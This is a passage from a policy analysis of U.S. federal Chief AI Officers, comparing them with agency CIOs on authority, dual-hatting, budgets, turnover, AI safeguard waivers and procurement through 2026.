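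The bureau's position depends on whether the tool is already in use. If it is not, delay hurts the bureau, which cannot start using the tool without the safeguards or a waiver. If the tool is already screening claims when the CAIO objects, M-25-21 requires the agency to safely discontinue its use but does not expressly authorize the CAIO to shut it down. A bureau that refused to stop could keep the tool running until the deputy secretary or agency head stepped in, much as a bureau in 1996 could keep spending on a project its CIO wanted to end.

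## Have Chief AI Officers met the same problems?

Chief AI Officers have met several of the same problems as CIOs, mainly divided attention, small budgets and frequent turnover. The public record mostly covers appointments and paperwork, so it is much harder to tell whether they can make a bureau obey them.

Kevin Walsh, a GAO director who works on IT and cybersecurity, compared CAIOs with CIOs in 2024, a few months after agencies had filled the CAIO posts. According to MeriTalk, he questioned whether CAIOs reported to anyone with much influence. He said CIOs had gained "a seat at the table", with much help from the FITARA scorecard, and he thought CAIOs needed one too. He also doubted that a part-time officer could do a job that sometimes meant keeping AI out.

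Walsh wanted CAIOs to monitor and control AI as well as write policy, but he warned against building a new silo or "just another bureaucratic checkpoint". It is hard to give an officer control without creating something of a checkpoint, since anyone who wants to use AI must then get past an officer who can block it. Congress faced the same difficulty in 1996, when it chose to make the CIO an adviser.

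Few other people have publicly compared CAIOs with CIOs, and some prefer a different precedent. Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer at the internet companies DoubleClick and AOL, told Axios in *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024) that such posts can be "just for show" unless companies give them real power. Nick Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, a research group, points to the chief data officers that Congress required in a law signed in 2019. Most agencies added the CAIO title to someone's existing job, and Hart said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* that agencies had often done the same with chief data officers.

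### The first appointments

The most thorough study of the early CAIOs is *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun et al., 2025), by researchers from Stanford, Brown and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. They searched public sources on 266 agencies, counting many bureaus separately, until October 20, 2024. They also interviewed CAIOs, whom they promised anonymity.

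Only 80 of the 266 agencies examined, or 30 percent, had a named CAIO. That figure overstates the gap, because many bureaus rely on their department's officer. All 24 CFO Act agencies had named someone, as had nine of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees.

Of the 80 officers, 71 (89 percent) were dual-hatted, meaning they also held another senior post. About 29 percent were also CIOs and 15 percent were chief data officers. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government, a computer science professor. More than half of the 80 had worked in technology outside government, but few of those had worked specifically on AI. One CAIO told the researchers that even the CAIO Council, where the officers meet, knew too little about AI.

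CAIOs were far more likely to hold another post than CIOs had been. When GAO interviewed 30 CIOs in 2011, 14 held another post. But the CIO post was 15 years old by then, and the law required CIOs to put it first. Agencies had only 60 days after M-24-10 to name a CAIO, so an existing official was the obvious choice. Wang and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it incomplete, since agencies had known for most of a year that the requirement was coming.

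The new officers also had little money. About 65 percent of the 266 agencies did not address AI in their budget requests for fiscal year 2025. Only 18 asked for money for the CAIO, and 20 asked for staff to support the post. Outside the Defense Department, the staff requests ranged from one to nine full-time positions, and the average request for a CAIO's office was $270,000. Defense asked for $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, who runs a much larger operation. The Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded."

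These figures probably understate what agencies spent. A CIO who is also CAIO can pay for AI work from the IT budget, and the researchers could count only money that agencies labeled for AI. Agencies also had to write their 2025 budget requests before they knew the final duties, because the White House sent the budget to Congress in March 2024, the same month that OMB finished M-24-10.

Agencies did much better on deadlines. All 24 CFO Act agencies published plans for complying with M-24-10, 19 of them on time and the other five within weeks. Of these 24 and the 11 other large agencies, 86 percent had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Under a 2019 order on AI, only five of 40 agencies, or 12 percent, had published the plans it required.

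The comparison slightly favors the later effort, because the 86 percent covers only large agencies. If each department's plan also counts for its bureaus, about 64 percent of all organizations in the study had responded, still a large improvement. OMB had made the task easier by giving agencies a template and telling them where on their websites to post the result.

A published plan is weak evidence of a CAIO's influence, just as written policy was for CIOs. Of the 42 agencies with full plans, 37 mentioned an AI governance body, but only 14 explained how that body would achieve its aims. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the officers were effective. They warned that the rush to meet deadlines could encourage "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules on paper and neglect the harder work of using AI well.

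### One official with both posts

Walsh's doubt about part-time officers is weakest when the CAIO is also the CIO, because the same person can refuse to fund an AI tool as CIO and refuse to waive its safeguards as CAIO. If one person held both jobs, the two officers' disagreement over a claims-screening tool, described in the previous section, could not arise.

Some of the CAIOs Wang and colleagues interviewed defended the arrangement on practical grounds. An insider already knows the agency's systems and has working relationships with the people who run them. One said that agencies may resist creating another executive post. Smaller agencies may not have enough AI work to fill one.

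CAIOs at larger agencies saw more value in a full-time officer. Questions from Congress, auditors and the press took up time they needed for the rest of the job. Federal laws, orders and guidance contained 94 AI-related requirements by September 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Not all of them apply to every CAIO, but someone in each agency has to work out which ones do.

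At the Office of Personnel Management, Taka Ariga was CAIO, chief data officer and director of enterprise data and AI at the same time. He told GovCIO Media & Research that combining the jobs had made decisions faster and accountability clearer, but that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". He said such arrangements can turn into "bureaucratic Jenga" without authority and capable staff.

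A second objection to having the CIO also serve as CAIO is the conflict of interest, which would remain even if the official had unlimited time. CIOs' offices build and buy AI systems, so the same person may promote a system, pay for it and then decide whether to exempt it from a safeguard. M-25-21's independent reviewer offers limited protection because the reviewer can only comment.

Giving the job to someone other than the CIO does not necessarily remove the conflict. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moved the CAIO title from its CIO, Scott Flanders, to Caroline Carusone, an executive who also directs one of its programs. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (2026) quotes her as wanting to judge AI by results such as inspectors spending less time on paperwork, rather than by the number of tools. She is probably closer than a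 CIO to the people who will use the tools, but she could also have to rule on AI in her own program, and she lacks the CIO's control over money. The NRC is merging its AI governance board with its data and investment boards, which may restore some of the CAIO's influence over spending.

The Treasury's CAIO, Paras Malik, is also counselor to the secretary, according to GovCIO Media & Research. The counselor post carries none of the CIO's legal powers, but it may give him the access to the agency head that many CIOs lacked.

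### Who holds the post now?

In 2024 the White House published a central list of CAIOs and compliance plans that covered 69 agencies. By July 2026 the CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* page listed 21 member agencies but not their officers. People outside government now have to assemble a list from agency websites, old compliance plans and LinkedIn profiles.

GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* does this, and its October 2026 update covers 21 of the 24 CFO Act agencies. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".) A count of its entries gives this picture:

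| CAIO in October 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Named, without an "acting" title | 9 |
| Named as acting | 7 |
| Unknown | 5 |

The figure in the top row may be too high. It includes the Interior Department, whose compliance plan names a CAIO who has since changed his LinkedIn title to AI systems architect. "Unknown" does not always mean vacant, since the Energy Department has a deputy CAIO. But all 24 agencies had publicly named an officer two years earlier, so it is a step backward that an outlet specializing in federal technology could not identify one at Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development (HUD), Justice or Social Security.

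At two of those five, the gap opened when a CIO left. Antoine McCord held both posts at Homeland Security until August 2026, and the department now has an acting CIO who may or may not also be CAIO. Eric Sidle held both at HUD before he moved to the Interior Department. FedScoop's *HUD officially elevates former EV engineer David Julian to CIO* (2026) reported Julian's appointment as CIO in October, but GovCIO Media & Research could not tell whether he had also become CAIO. When one person holds both jobs, a single departure can therefore leave both vacant, a drawback that did not emerge in the 2024 interviews.

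The Department of Health and Human Services has not had a permanent CAIO for some time. Micky Tripathi became acting CAIO while the department searched for a permanent one, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *The CAIOs Leading Responsible AI Development Across Government*. Clark Minor and then David Hong later also served as acting CAIO.

By October 2026, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* had studied 27 former CAIOs and found that most had continued in the careers they already had.

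It is too early to say that CAIOs leave faster than CIOs, whose median tenure was about 32 months in GAO's last audit. Most agencies had no CAIO before 2024, so nearly everyone who has left must have served a short term. Long-serving officers such as Christopher Alvares at Agriculture and Zach Whitman at the General Services Administration, both CAIOs since 2023, are still in their jobs, so their full tenures are not yet known. The change of president in January 2025 also removed several political appointees at once.

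It is also unclear whether dual-hatting has declined. The October roster lists a CAIO at 16 CFO Act agencies, and at least nine of the 16 also hold a post as CIO, chief technology officer or head of data. Three of them are CIOs, at Commerce, Labor and Health and Human Services. If the new CIOs at Homeland Security and HUD are also CAIOs, five of 18 CAIOs would be CIOs, almost exactly the share Wang and colleagues found in 2024.

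In July 2026, GovCIO Media & Research counted 11 of the 15 cabinet departments with overlapping technology chief roles, but that count includes overlaps that do not involve the CAIO, such as a security chief with a second job. In a survey by the Data Foundation and Deloitte, 30 percent of the chief data officers who replied were also CAIOs in 2025, but only about 23 of the 189 people surveyed (12 percent) replied.

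### The Federal CAIO

The Federal CAIO was dual-hatted as well. The council's page lists the Federal CAIO as the council's chair and Greg Barbaccia, then the Federal CIO at OMB, as its leader. When he announced his departure, an OMB spokesperson praised his work as "Federal CIO and Chief AI Officer" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*). Barbaccia also held two roles at the General Services Administration.

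Barbaccia left at the end of August 2026 and returned to Palantir, a software company. A month later, FedScoop's *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Environmental Protection Agency's CIO would succeed him. Barbaccia welcomed the choice on the record. It was unclear whether Farmer would also become Federal CAIO.

The White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He leads a new task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The other members President Trump named run the Federal Trade Commission, the Office of Personnel Management and research at the Pentagon. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The task force covers more than agencies' own use of AI, so CAIOs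 who want White House support may find the White House focused on other AI issues.

### Are agencies following the safeguards?

M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to apply its safeguards to high-impact AI. There is still little public evidence of how well they have done so. Agencies must publish summaries of the waivers that CAIOs grant, but the summaries leave out any system that a bureau never reported to its CAIO.

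CAIOs' workload is growing quickly. According to a July 2025 GAO report, also called *Artificial Intelligence*, the number of uses listed in 11 agencies' AI inventories nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282. Many were still at an early stage, and most were for internal support work that is unlikely to be high-impact, but a CAIO's staff still has to check which uses are.

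Staff cuts have made some safeguards harder to apply. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said the cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person reviewing AI's work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If the department also lacks reviewers for high-impact systems, which require human oversight, its CAIO will have to find the staff, grant waivers or tell programs to stop using the systems.

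The administration's priorities may make the last of these choices less likely. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) argue that CAIOs used to win credit mainly for overseeing AI and now win it for getting systems into use. That is a reasonable reading of the two OMB memos, but the paper's evidence about the officers is weaker. It counts only nine current members of the CAIO Council, including Justice's Jonathan Mayer, who had left in early 2025 according to GovCIO Media & Research.

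GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases at Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, and found a familiar weakness. None of the four agencies was systematically recording what it learned. Officials said their policies did not require it, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, even though OMB had told agencies to share such knowledge. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some of an AI model's maps and other geographic results with state partners because the contract had not secured the rights to the data.

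All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies. Agencies had done little beyond their explicit instructions, as with the CIO duties missing from OMB's guidance. In 2026 GAO reported that OMB's instructions on AI still did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified, and suggested using the CAIO Council to share solutions.

### Where the comparison is weak

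In principle, CIOs could control technology by controlling purchases, but that works less well for AI. Walsh pointed out that agencies would rarely set out to buy a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, because AI would come built into other tools. GAO's 2026 review found that vendors sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had not asked for it. A vendor can also add an AI feature to software that an agency bought years ago, leaving the CIO no new contract to approve.

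CIOs also had trouble with hidden purchases, as the $4.5 billion in unidentified IT commitments showed. But an agency can find a mislabeled contract by going through its spending records, while finding a new AI feature requires knowing how the software has changed and how employees use it. Agencies also need to know what counts as AI, and the Treasury complained in its 2024 compliance plan that federal guidance on this kept changing. Giving CAIOs a CIO's full power over contracts would therefore solve less than FITARA's history might suggest, because they would still miss some AI.

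The two offices also deal with different kinds of failure. The projects that led to the Clinger-Cohen Act ran late and wasted billions, and much of the later scorecard measured savings and delivery. An AI system can be cheap, delivered on time and popular with its users, and still wrongly reject people's claims. Those people may never learn that AI was involved, and their losses do not appear in the agency's accounts.

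This difference is one of degree, since old computer systems can also deny people benefits and AI can also waste money. Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool for suicide prevention in January 2023 because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. An ordinary IT review could have led to the same decision. But staff did not write down what they had learned, and the next team to consider such a tool will need to know how this one affected patients as well as what it cost.

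The third difference is the speed of change. Most of the CIOs and former executives GAO interviewed in 2004 thought a CIO needed three to five years to be effective. In half that time, OMB issued and replaced a set of rules for CAIOs, and federal uses of generative AI grew from a handful to hundreds. Officials at four of the 12 agencies GAO questioned in 2025 said the technology was changing so fast that it was hard to settle their policies.

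A CAIO can refuse a waiver in the first week, without waiting for a budget cycle, so the estimate for CIOs may be too long for that part of the job. Changing how an agency works still takes time. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that when technologists join the government for a few years, career staff who dislike a new tool can wait for them to leave. A reluctant bureau can do the same with a CAIO who leaves after a year.
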